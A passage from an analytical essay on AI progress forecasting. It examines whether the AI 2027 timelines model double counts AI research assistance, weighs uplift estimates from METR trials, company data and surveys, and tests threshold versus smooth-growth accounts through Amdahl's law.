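### One bend in the trend, two explanations

Johnson also objected to how the model justified superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting it. The first was a conceptual argument that resembled Kokotajlo's argument about skills. The second was METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months for the whole record. But the model also assumed that AI help was speeding up research, and Johnson argued that this could explain the faster doubling by itself. He wrote that using the faster doubling to justify an additional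 superexponential term was double counting evidence.

He also questioned whether AI had sped up research at all. Epoch AI's figures, which the forecasters cited, showed software progressing at a constant rate and making up a shrinking share of all AI progress. He thought slight evidence of a speedup might support either term alone, but not both.

titotal suspected the same overlap, for a different reason. On the superexponential curve with median values, the time horizon eventually grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company could not gain much compute, data or staff in so short a time. Faster research by AI could not be the cause either, because the model handled that separately. titotal therefore wondered whether the intuition behind the curve already contained AI help.

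Lifland replied that the two effects were clearly separate. One concerns how quickly effective compute grows, and the other concerns how much longer the time horizon becomes for a given increase in effective compute:

doublings per month = doublings per tenfold rise in effective compute × tenfold rises per month

Superexponential growth in Lifland's sense raises the first factor and AI help raises the second, so the model's structure does not count anything twice.

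The distinction also partly explains titotal's five weeks. Lifland measures task length by how long the task takes people. If an AI system became slightly better at planning and at noticing its own mistakes, and these skills decide success on very long tasks, it might start passing 1,000-year and 10,000-year tasks at almost the same moment. Its horizon would leap although the system had changed little. Lifland and his colleagues accepted that such a sudden leap would be harder to defend on a scale of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task.

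Showing that the factors are separate, however, does not answer Johnson's point about evidence. METR's graph shows only their product, not how much each contributes to the bend. In the exchange, Lifland again said there was already some empirical evidence of superexponential growth, but this was the evidence in dispute.

The overlap was more serious in the published version of the code than in the intended one. In the published version, AI help made progress more than 60% faster between 2022 and 2025. That could explain a good part of a drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.5, so Johnson's criticism was fair for the model as published. In the intended version, the multiplier rose only from about 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024. This would have sped up software progress by about 5% and overall progress by half that, so almost all of the change in doubling time would need another explanation.

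Superexponential growth is only one possible explanation for the faster recent progress. METR suggested that companies had begun training models to act as agents, which might be a one-time gain. Release dates would also make recent progress look faster than it was if companies once held back finished models for seven months and later for only one. Lifland and Jurkovic at first cited these shrinking delays as support for superexponential growth, but Lifland agreed to remove the argument after titotal pointed out that the delays suggested the opposite.

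The data also barely constrain how strong the superexponential term should be. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's results, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

### How much depends on the second term

The dispute matters because the superexponential term has a large effect on the forecast. The table uses Lifland's median values for the 16.3 doublings and leaves out the small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models. The first column of results assumes AI help stays at its 2024 level.

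| Time per doubling | No added AI help | Published m | Intended m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| 10% shorter each time | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |

With the intended curve, the wait is 73 months without growing AI help or shortening doublings. Growing AI help alone reduces it to about 48 months, shortening doublings alone to about 37, and both together to 24. If the available evidence supported only one of them, the 24-month forecast would be 13 to 24 months too early, which is at least ten times the error from the level double count.

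The superexponential term can make the starting time horizon almost irrelevant. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), whatever its starting value. A reader who set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds still got a most likely arrival date in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland and his colleagues answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI systems already are.

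The second model contained a smaller overlap. It shortened the median doubling time from 4.5 months to three once AI systems matched the best people on RE-Bench, partly because growth might be superexponential by then. But it applied the shorter time to every simulation, so those that were supposed to have steady growth also got some of the benefit of superexponential growth. When titotal objected, the forecasters conceded that they had not handled this well, but said it made little difference to the dates.

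By December 2025, Lifland and his colleagues agreed that the recent acceleration was not strong evidence of superexponential growth, and said they relied more on conceptual arguments. The main one was that horizons must eventually become infinite, which avoids Johnson's objection because it does not depend on the acceleration. Dropping the acceleration as evidence did not make Lifland less confident, and he told AXRP that his probability for superexponential growth had risen from 45% to about 90%.

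But the argument doesn't settle the timing or strength of the effect. Lifland said in the same interview that he had originally chosen the 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. Later he estimated how hard different jumps in task length would be, without first checking what his answers implied for the forecast, and gave some weight to fitting past data. His belief that the horizon would eventually become infinite hardly depended on those data, so he felt uneasy about using them to set the strength of the effect.

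The May 2025 update had already made the bend less relevant. Superexponential growth began immediately in about a quarter of its simulations, and in most of the others it began only after the horizon had lengthened. As titotal pointed out, a bend in 2024 cannot be evidence for superexponential growth that has not yet begun.

The graph that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario did not come from the full model. It was meant to show a simplified curve with no separate term for AI help, in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last instead of 10%. Lifland and Kokotajlo later described the larger figure as a crude way of accounting for AI help. The shortcut was workable for illustrating one scenario, but it shows how closely the effect of AI help resembles that of shrinking doubling times on a graph of time horizons.

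The ECI could help to tell superexponential growth of Lifland's kind apart from the effect of AI help. Lifland and his colleagues expected the ECI to rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially, since it does not score AI systems by how long tasks take people. AI help would still make effective compute grow faster, and so would make the ECI rise faster over time. If they are right, a large contribution from AI help should bend both the ECI trend and the time-horizon trend, while superexponential growth of Lifland's kind should bend only the time-horizon trend.

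## The reply that AI help has been too small to show in past data

In reply to the charge of double counting, one participant in the 2025 forum thread agreed that AI assistance had been speeding up AI progress, but put the speedup at only "single-digit percentage points", too little to distinguish from zero in the data. The participant added that if trends continued, the effect would become large and might then more than make up for slower growth in compute.

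If this reply is right, the level version of the objection is much weaker, because correcting for a past multiplier m₀ of 1.02 or 1.05 hardly changes a forecast. But help that was negligible in early 2025 could have become substantial by late 2026, and a forecaster who fits a new trend to recent models would then include that help in the baseline.

### From faster coding to faster progress

The discussion started from research engineers' reports of a more than threefold gain. One reply guessed that even if coding were three times as fast, algorithmic progress might be only about 30% faster. Another added that compute accounts for about half of AI progress. With m at 1.3:

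overall pace = (1 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.15

A threefold speedup in coding therefore makes overall progress 15% faster. One of the people who doubted the threefold figure programmed most days in an area where AI was especially useful, and reported a speedup of about 1.5x, or perhaps 2x in a good week. If coding speed and software progress are related as in the guess above, a 1.5x speedup gives an m of about 1.1 and makes overall progress 5% faster.

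Forecasters who estimated m directly got similar numbers. Lifland and his colleagues collected estimates from six forecasters, which gave a combined figure of 1.09 for early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. All six had worked on the AI 2027 timelines forecast or with the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

The AI 2027 forecasters had also asked a handful of current and former researchers at leading AI companies by what factor AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, and received five answers between November 2024 and March 2025. Four were between 1.05 and 1.3, and the fifth was 2. The forecasters suspected that even the lower answers were too high, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work with faster progress.

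One critic disputed such small numbers, telling the forecasters in 2025 that the true multiplier was probably nearer 2. The critic cited a researcher who claimed to get two to ten times as much done and a manager who no longer considered engineering a bottleneck. Both reports are about people's work, so they are evidence of labour uplift at most.

### Whether help of this size could be seen

METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. Suppose that m was 1.09 throughout that period. AI help then made overall progress 4.5% faster, and without it the doubling time would have been:

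131 × (1 + 1.09) / 2 = 137 days

The six-day difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Over three years it would add up to about a third of a doubling. That would make the newest model's time horizon 28% longer, which is well within the twofold error on any single measurement. The reply was therefore correct that nobody could detect help of this size in the data.

But much more help than that could also fail to show in the data. m would have to average about 1.46 for the doubling time without AI help to exceed 161 days. An average of 1.4, which few people in the 2025 thread would have called small, would still leave it inside the interval. Steady help of any size would not bend the trend at all. The absence of a visible effect is compatible with any multiplier from 1 to nearly 1.5, so the claim that the true value was close to 1 needs other evidence.

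### Trials with and without AI

Early experiments found large gains on small tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at 56%. They point out that such a task is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learn from.

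Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with sixteen developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

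Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial measured coding time in a setting that was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Code for a new machine-learning experiment is usually shorter and doesn't need to be maintained for as long. The result therefore doesn't show that AI was slowing research at AI companies in early 2025. It does make the large self-reported gains from that period hard to trust, because these developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points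 and got its direction wrong. That helps the small-uplift reply, because its main opponents relied on such reports.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

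METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

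So the trial omitted many of the tasks on which AI helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will work without it, which makes it harder to measure m against research with no AI help.

### Records of code output

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer proposes adding to a project.

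Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Other things at the company also changed over that period, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46, which combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that builds up with use.

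The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and two alternative methods gave factors of only 1.14 and 1.18, the second not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

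The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which may help explain why Becker and colleagues found no benefit in mature projects. The increased output shifted work to reviewers, who each had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The study measures coding output, which rises faster than useful work if checking code becomes the bottleneck.

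Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor comes from a company that does AI research, and Kwa used it to estimate labour uplift. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, M is the rise in code output, and AI gives no help with anything else, then:

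labour uplift = M^β

When M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Kwa chose one half for β because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other research work, and the result barely changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a coding speedup of about 5 is enough, and the uplift is 2.91. When he assumed that AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, the range fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

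The models are more robust than the output figure that goes into them. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, pull requests were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by a factor in the middle of that range, the real rise in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching long experiments, and such code adds little to the research.

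Kwa considers these problems unlikely to bring the uplift below 2, and his central estimate is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in output is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6.

### Surveys and forecasters' estimates

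METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. METR asked separately about speed and value. For example, someone who uses AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the display may add little value to the project. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

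Value is the better measure of labour uplift because it reflects how much each person contributes. The median answer to one of the value questions was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 as a forecast for March 2027. Respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and for all three they had to imagine their work without AI, which the developers in the first trial did badly.

METR found further reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

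The AI Futures Project published new estimates in August 2026. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled coding speed at leading AI companies. He took 1.04, the result for new developers in METR's second trial, as a rough lower bound. He also considered an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 with an average of 4, and a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI raised research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7.

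Kokotajlo also estimated that the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. Projecting backwards from a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026 gives 1.19 a year earlier and 1.08 in February 2025. If these figures are right, the small-uplift reply was correct when its author made it, but AI help became substantial soon afterwards.

However, the evidence for such rapid growth is weak. It comes largely from two Anthropic surveys, which gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The first figure is the median for a group chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by employees should not affect the growth rate unless they are exaggerating more over time. But working 1.25 times as fast means taking 20% less time, and developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them exactly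 that much when it had actually slowed them down. If the true gain in September 2025 was close to zero, the surveys cannot show how fast it has doubled since.

### What the measurements imply for m

None of these studies measured the progress multiplier itself. Converting their results takes two steps. Kwa's formula turns a gain in coding into labour uplift by taking the square root. For the second step he cites an argument by Greenblatt that, with compute held fixed, research speeds up by about the 0.55th power of labour uplift:

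m = (labour uplift)^0.55

The two steps convert the threefold coding gain in the forum thread into a labour uplift of 1.73 and an m of 1.35, close to the participant's guess of 1.3. The table shows the results of the same steps for the later evidence.

| Estimate | What it measures | Reported gain | Labour uplift | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Coding | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
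| He and colleagues, April 2026 | Coding | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding | 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Labour | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.34 |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | Labour | 2 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | Labour | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.66 |

The rows differ in the people they cover as well as in method. Most of the developers in the first two did not work at AI companies, and METR thinks its trial missed the largest gains. Kokotajlo's 2 may also represent a smaller speedup than it appears to. An earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model expressed coding uplift as extra engineers and took the square root of that uplift to get the equivalent gain in speed. If his 2 measures uplift this way, the implied m is only 1.10.

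The power of 0.55 is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that a 30-fold speedup of researchers yields a multiplier of about 7 corresponds to a power of 0.57, close to 0.55. But Lifland and Jurkovic's suggestion that a 50% rise in productivity speeds up algorithms by 15% corresponds to a power of about 0.34. Using 0.34 lowers m from 1.66 to 1.37 for Kwa's estimate and from 1.46 to 1.27 for METR's survey.

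Even so, most estimates of labour uplift at AI companies in 2026 are well above the early-2025 figure of 1.09. On Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 1.2 makes overall progress 10% faster and an uplift of 1.66 makes it 33% faster. Both speedups are larger than the single-digit percentages in the original reply. The estimates are also compatible with Anthropic's judgment that AI had not doubled its overall pace of progress, which would take an uplift of about 3.5.

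### How the error grows

AI help seems to have arrived late in the period whose trend forecasters extend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search for traces of AI authorship in the public AI research code of 224 organisations. The search found none in the first quarter of 2024, but by the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained them. The search measures the adoption of coding tools, not how much they helped, and it could easily miss answers copied from a chatbot. But it suggests that AI agents contributed very little code to the field before 2024.

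The reply therefore still holds for METR's original trend, which ends in early 2025. Most of the six years it covers passed with almost no AI help, so m₀ was probably no higher than 1.02. In the 60-month example, where m rises from 1.1 to 8.5 along the curve Lifland had intended, dividing m by 1.02 lengthens the wait by about half a month.

Later baselines include more AI help. Code output per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. Taken at face value, these figures imply an m of 1.29, 1.62 and 1.77. They are probably too high, for the reasons Kwa and Rush give, but a trend fitted only to models from those three quarters could have an m₀ of around 1.5.

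The next table shows how that affects the 60-month example. In every row, m rises from its present value to 8.5 at the target, and the corrected forecast divides m by m₀.

| Average m during the baseline | m now | Uncorrected wait in months | Corrected wait in months | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.2 | 38.6 | 9.4 |

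The first row is the AI 2027 model's own case. In the last row, the same oversight makes the wait more than nine months too short, an error about as large as the one the faulty interpolation curve caused in that model. The uncorrected wait falls by ten months from the first row to the last, while the corrected wait stays between 38 and 40 months. Most of that fall comes from double counting AI help that the trend already includes.

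The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in its newer model. To estimate how much capability a given increase in effective compute brings, its forecasters compared observed progress with the growth of effective compute. For convenience, they used the growth that researchers would have achieved without AI. They dropped this shortcut in August 2026 because it was "increasingly false". It had understated the growth of effective compute and so overstated how much capability each increase brought. The model then applied this overstated relationship to a future in which AI help made effective compute grow faster, so its predicted date for AI automating coding was too early.

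The size of the correction a forecaster needs depends on which years the baseline covers. If coding uplift has followed Kokotajlo's path, it averaged about 1.2 from the start of 2024 to August 2026, but about 1.5 over the last twelve months of that period. A forecaster who extends only the recent trend can therefore no longer assume that m₀ is close to 1.

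## The reply that AI help becomes large only above a capability threshold

Another reply to the double-counting objection is that AI help stays close to zero until AI systems can do some decisive part of research, such as all of the coding, and then rises quickly. A trend that ends before the rise would contain no AI help. Its m₀ would be 1, and a forecaster could apply the full multiplier m to it without counting anything twice. But a later rise leaves less time for AI to speed up research, so the help saves fewer months.

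### Why help could stay near zero

Researchers can ignore tools that would slow them down, so AI systems can improve for years, from useless to poor, while m stays at 1. But m can fall below 1 when people misjudge their tools and use ones that slow them down, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

Work that AI cannot do also holds up the rest. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in the 1960s about programs that can only partly run in parallel, and forecasters now apply Amdahl's law to research. Let f stand for the share of the work that AI does instantly and at no cost. People do the rest at their old speed, so a job that used to take one month takes 1 − f months:

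speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 99% automation makes research another ten times faster, although it covers 9% of the original work. As f rises steadily, the speedup therefore stays small for a long time and then climbs steeply.

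AI work is never quite free, since it takes time to run and people have to check it. If AI does its share s times as fast as people would, checking included, the formula becomes:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 90% and s at 10, the speedup is 5.3 instead of 10. If f is a share of researchers' own hours, the formula gives labour uplift. It gives m only if f is a share of all the work that software progress has to wait for, including experiments.

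The formula shows why AI can write most of a company's code without transforming its research. Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code that Anthropic used to develop future models, according to a TIME story cited in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026). If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, as Kwa assumed, AI was doing 35% to 45% of their work, and the speedup was between 1.5 and 1.8. Putting the shares of code directly into the formula would give 3.3 to 10 instead. Time spent checking the code would lower the speedup, and m would be lower still.

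### Working around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, like a program that must execute the same steps however fast the processor is. Researchers can change the job by putting more effort into tasks that have become faster and less into those that remain slow, or by dropping a slow task. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, expect synthetic data to partly replace data gathered from people, whose collection AI could not otherwise speed up much.

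How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 100 times faster.

| Relation between coding and other work | Speedup of research |
|---|---|
| Each project needs both in fixed proportions (Amdahl's law) | 2 |
| Extra code partly makes up for less of the other work (Kwa's simplest model) | 10 |
| Code can replace all other work | 100 |

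Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a 100-fold coding speedup gives a multiplier of about 5, which is between the values in the first two rows. To get 5 from Amdahl's law alone, coding would have to make up about 81% of the work.

They also argue that Amdahl's law leaves out the quality of research. They imagine an AI system that chooses experiments far better than people do but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. The law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But if the experiments it chooses are three times as valuable, research advances three times as fast, even though each experiment takes just as long to carry out.

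The gain from better choices of experiments could be large. In a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its best with one whose researchers were all at its median. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from the choice of experiments. The respondents were friends of the forecasters and were guessing, so the figures are rough.

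This way around the bottleneck will probably become available late. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expect AI to master carrying out experiments before it masters choosing them, because code is easier to evaluate and there is more of it to train on. Until AI systems also develop good judgment, they mostly speed up coding, where Amdahl's law limits the overall gain most. This answer to the law is therefore partly an argument that m will rise late.

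### Newman's argument and his corrections

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) applied that law to the later stages of the AI 2027 forecast. The forecasters had estimated that people without AI or additional compute would need well over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They then shortened this to about a year by applying multipliers that rose from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25, 250 and finally 2,000.

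Such multipliers require AI to speed up almost all of the work. By Amdahl's law, at most 20% of the work can stay at human speed with a multiplier of 5, 4% with a multiplier of 25, and 0.05% with a multiplier of 2,000. Newman thought that making better AI models involved far more than running experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and he expected some of these activities to be hard to automate. In the comments he imagined 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, so research can speed up at most 100 times.

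Ryan Greenblatt answered that the forecast's definitions rule this out. Its second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, must do the whole job of the best human researchers, so any skill that would hold it back must already be at their level. It also works 30 times as fast, so even if it were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time. That raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

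Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI had reached them. He agreed with Greenblatt that his real disagreement was about either the time needed to get from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, which he expected to be longer, or how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

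The correction leaves Newman's argument intact for AI systems that have not reached a milestone. They still have weak skills, and speed and numbers don't always make up for those. In his example, many fast AI agents may be worth little if they choose poor experiments. This is the period that matters for adding AI help to a trend, because the AI 2027 timelines model had m rising from 1.1 to 8.5 before the superhuman coder arrived. If weak skills keep m low until then, most of the rise comes at the end of that period.

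Greenblatt thought compute was the real limit on very large speedups. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would surely speed up progress more than 1,000 times. Newman's objections would apply equally to mathematics, so the difference must be that AI research needs experiments. Greenblatt guessed that better judgment and flawless execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He assumed that the best employees use compute ten times as well as the median ones, and that AI could exceed the best by twice that gap (10 × 10). With the factor of 3.25 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey instead of ten, the same reasoning gives about 11.

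### Why the last part of coding might matter most

Anyone who argues for a threshold has to explain why AI would overcome many obstacles at about the same time. In his exchange with Newman, Greenblatt said he expected nearly all cognitive work, leaving aside vision and physical tasks, to become fully automated at around the same time. His reason was that an AI system that matched the best researchers would probably have to learn about as efficiently as people do, and could then quickly pick up whatever abilities it still lacked. Newman expected AI systems' abilities to stay much more uneven.

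Coding may have a threshold of its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a company that gives its most valuable team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. Once coding takes almost no time, a team with all the chips could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, making it about five times as fast.

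A simple model reproduces both figures. Let c be the time the team spends coding for each experiment and e the time the experiment takes on 20% of the chips. With all the chips, the experiment takes e/5:

gain from having all the chips = (c + e) / (c + e/5)

The gain is 1.5 if coding takes 1.4 times as long as the experiment. If AI doubles coding speed, the gain rises to 1.9. It reaches 3.4 when coding is ten times faster and 4.7 when it is 100 times faster. So the benefit depends on coding becoming very fast, but it grows steadily with coding speed and has no sharp threshold.

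### Telling a threshold from a smooth curve

Smooth growth can easily look like a threshold. On the curve Lifland had intended, m − 1 doubles with every 9.6 months of progress in the 60-month example, so more than half of the total rise comes in the last doubling, when m goes from 4.75 to 8.5. By then progress is so fast that this doubling takes less than three calendar months. On a linear scale, the curve looks flat and then shoots up, although every doubling of m − 1 takes the same amount of progress.

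The two accounts make different predictions for the years before the rise. With a true threshold, m stays at 1 throughout those years, and a careful trial would find no effect on progress. With smooth growth, AI help always produces some gain, which doubles at regular intervals. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, m − 1 would form a straight line, which could be extended to predict years in advance when the help would become large.

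Other paths lie between these two. A reader commenting on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in which Lifland and his colleagues corrected their curve, asked whether m might stay at 1 until AI could write usable research code and then climb gradually. Amdahl's law suggests another path, on which f starts at zero now and rises by the same amount with each month of progress. The table compares four paths in the 60-month example. In the first, m stays at 1 until now and then grows by a constant percentage, as in the code the forecasters originally published.

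| Path of m | 24 months of progress ago | Now | After 30 months of progress | Just after 45 months of progress | Wait in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 until now, then grows by a constant percentage | 1 | 1 | 2.92 | 4.98 | 32.6 |
| m − 1 grows exponentially | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.87 | 3.55 | 39.0 |
| Automated share f rises steadily | 1 | 1 | 1.79 | 2.96 | 40.9 |
| Threshold after 45 months of progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.50 | 48.2 |

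In the last row, the first 45 months of progress take 45 months because AI gives no help. After that, the overall pace is (1 + 8.5) / 2 = 4.75, and the remaining 15 months of progress take 3.2 months.

The threshold path involves no double counting, because AI contributed nothing to the trend. But AI help saves only 11.8 of the 60 months on this path, compared with 21 on the smooth path. A forecaster who switches from the smooth path to the threshold path therefore adds 9.2 months to the wait. Staying on the smooth path and dividing out the help that 2024 already contained would add only 1.2 months.

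We cannot tell from old data which of the four paths is right. On all of them, m lies between 1 and 1.1 up to now and ends at 8.5, yet the waits differ by almost 16 months. A good backcast is weak evidence that a path is right. In the first row, a floor of 1 removes the absurd past values that titotal found in the published curve, but the wait rises only from 31.4 months to 32.6. Capability trends are also too noisy to identify the right path.

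### Where the threshold might lie

No data establish where the threshold lies, so its position is a free parameter. In the example, moving the threshold later by one month of progress adds 0.79 months to the wait. A threshold after 15 months of progress gives a wait of 24.5 months, and one after 30 months gives 36.3. A threshold after about 33 months gives the same date as the smooth path. A forecaster who sees no speedup can always say that the threshold is still ahead, so the claim is testable only if they name the decisive ability in advance.

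The ability to write usable research code is one candidate for the threshold, and Anthropic's figures suggest that AI passed it by early 2026. No estimate of m for that year is close to 8.5. If this was the threshold, m began to rise gradually instead of jumping. Full automation of coding, another possible threshold, is still untested because AI writes 70% to 90% of a company's code, not all of it, and people still decide what the code should do and check the results.

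The history of AI tools also counts against a single sharp threshold. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023. Over the next two years, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code directly, sometimes whole files. If each kind of task has its own threshold and AI crosses them in turn, the total help rises in many small steps that look like a smooth curve.

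A defender of the threshold can answer that people can use AI without being helped by it, as METR's first trial showed. Amdahl's law also implies that automating the first tasks should have little effect. But the strict form of the reply requires m to be 1 before the rise, and most estimates for 2026 put it between 1.1 and 1.7. For the strict form to be true, either all of those estimates must be wrong or the rise must have already begun.

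Newman suggested recording what share of research tasks AI speeds up by factors such as 1.1, 1.5 and 2. Modest gains across a steadily widening range of tasks would count against his doubts, while large gains confined to the same few tasks, or a continuing need for just as much human supervision, would support them. This record would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because it would show how much work AI still can't speed up. The models by the researcher Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project need the same information, since they calculate how automation spreads instead of assuming a threshold.

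The largest gains may instead come early. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that coding assistants have already made researchers far more productive but that further help will bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also resemble one another, so extra copies tend to try the same solutions. Lambert thinks agents will do well at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He expects that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

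If Lambert is right, the large gains from AI help come early rather than late, contrary to the threshold reply. A trend fitted to recent models would already include much of the help AI will give, so m/m₀ would stay close to 1 and there would be little speedup left to add.

Even if there is a threshold, the reply applies only to trends that end before AI crosses it. Suppose that AI crosses the threshold in the example and a forecaster fits a new trend to the months afterward. Progress now runs at 4.75 times the unaided pace, so the remaining progress, which would take 15 months unaided, will take 3.2 months. If the forecaster still believes that the trend contains no AI help, they will multiply the pace by 4.75 again and expect to reach the target in 20 days.

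## Models that calculate AI help instead of adding it to a trend

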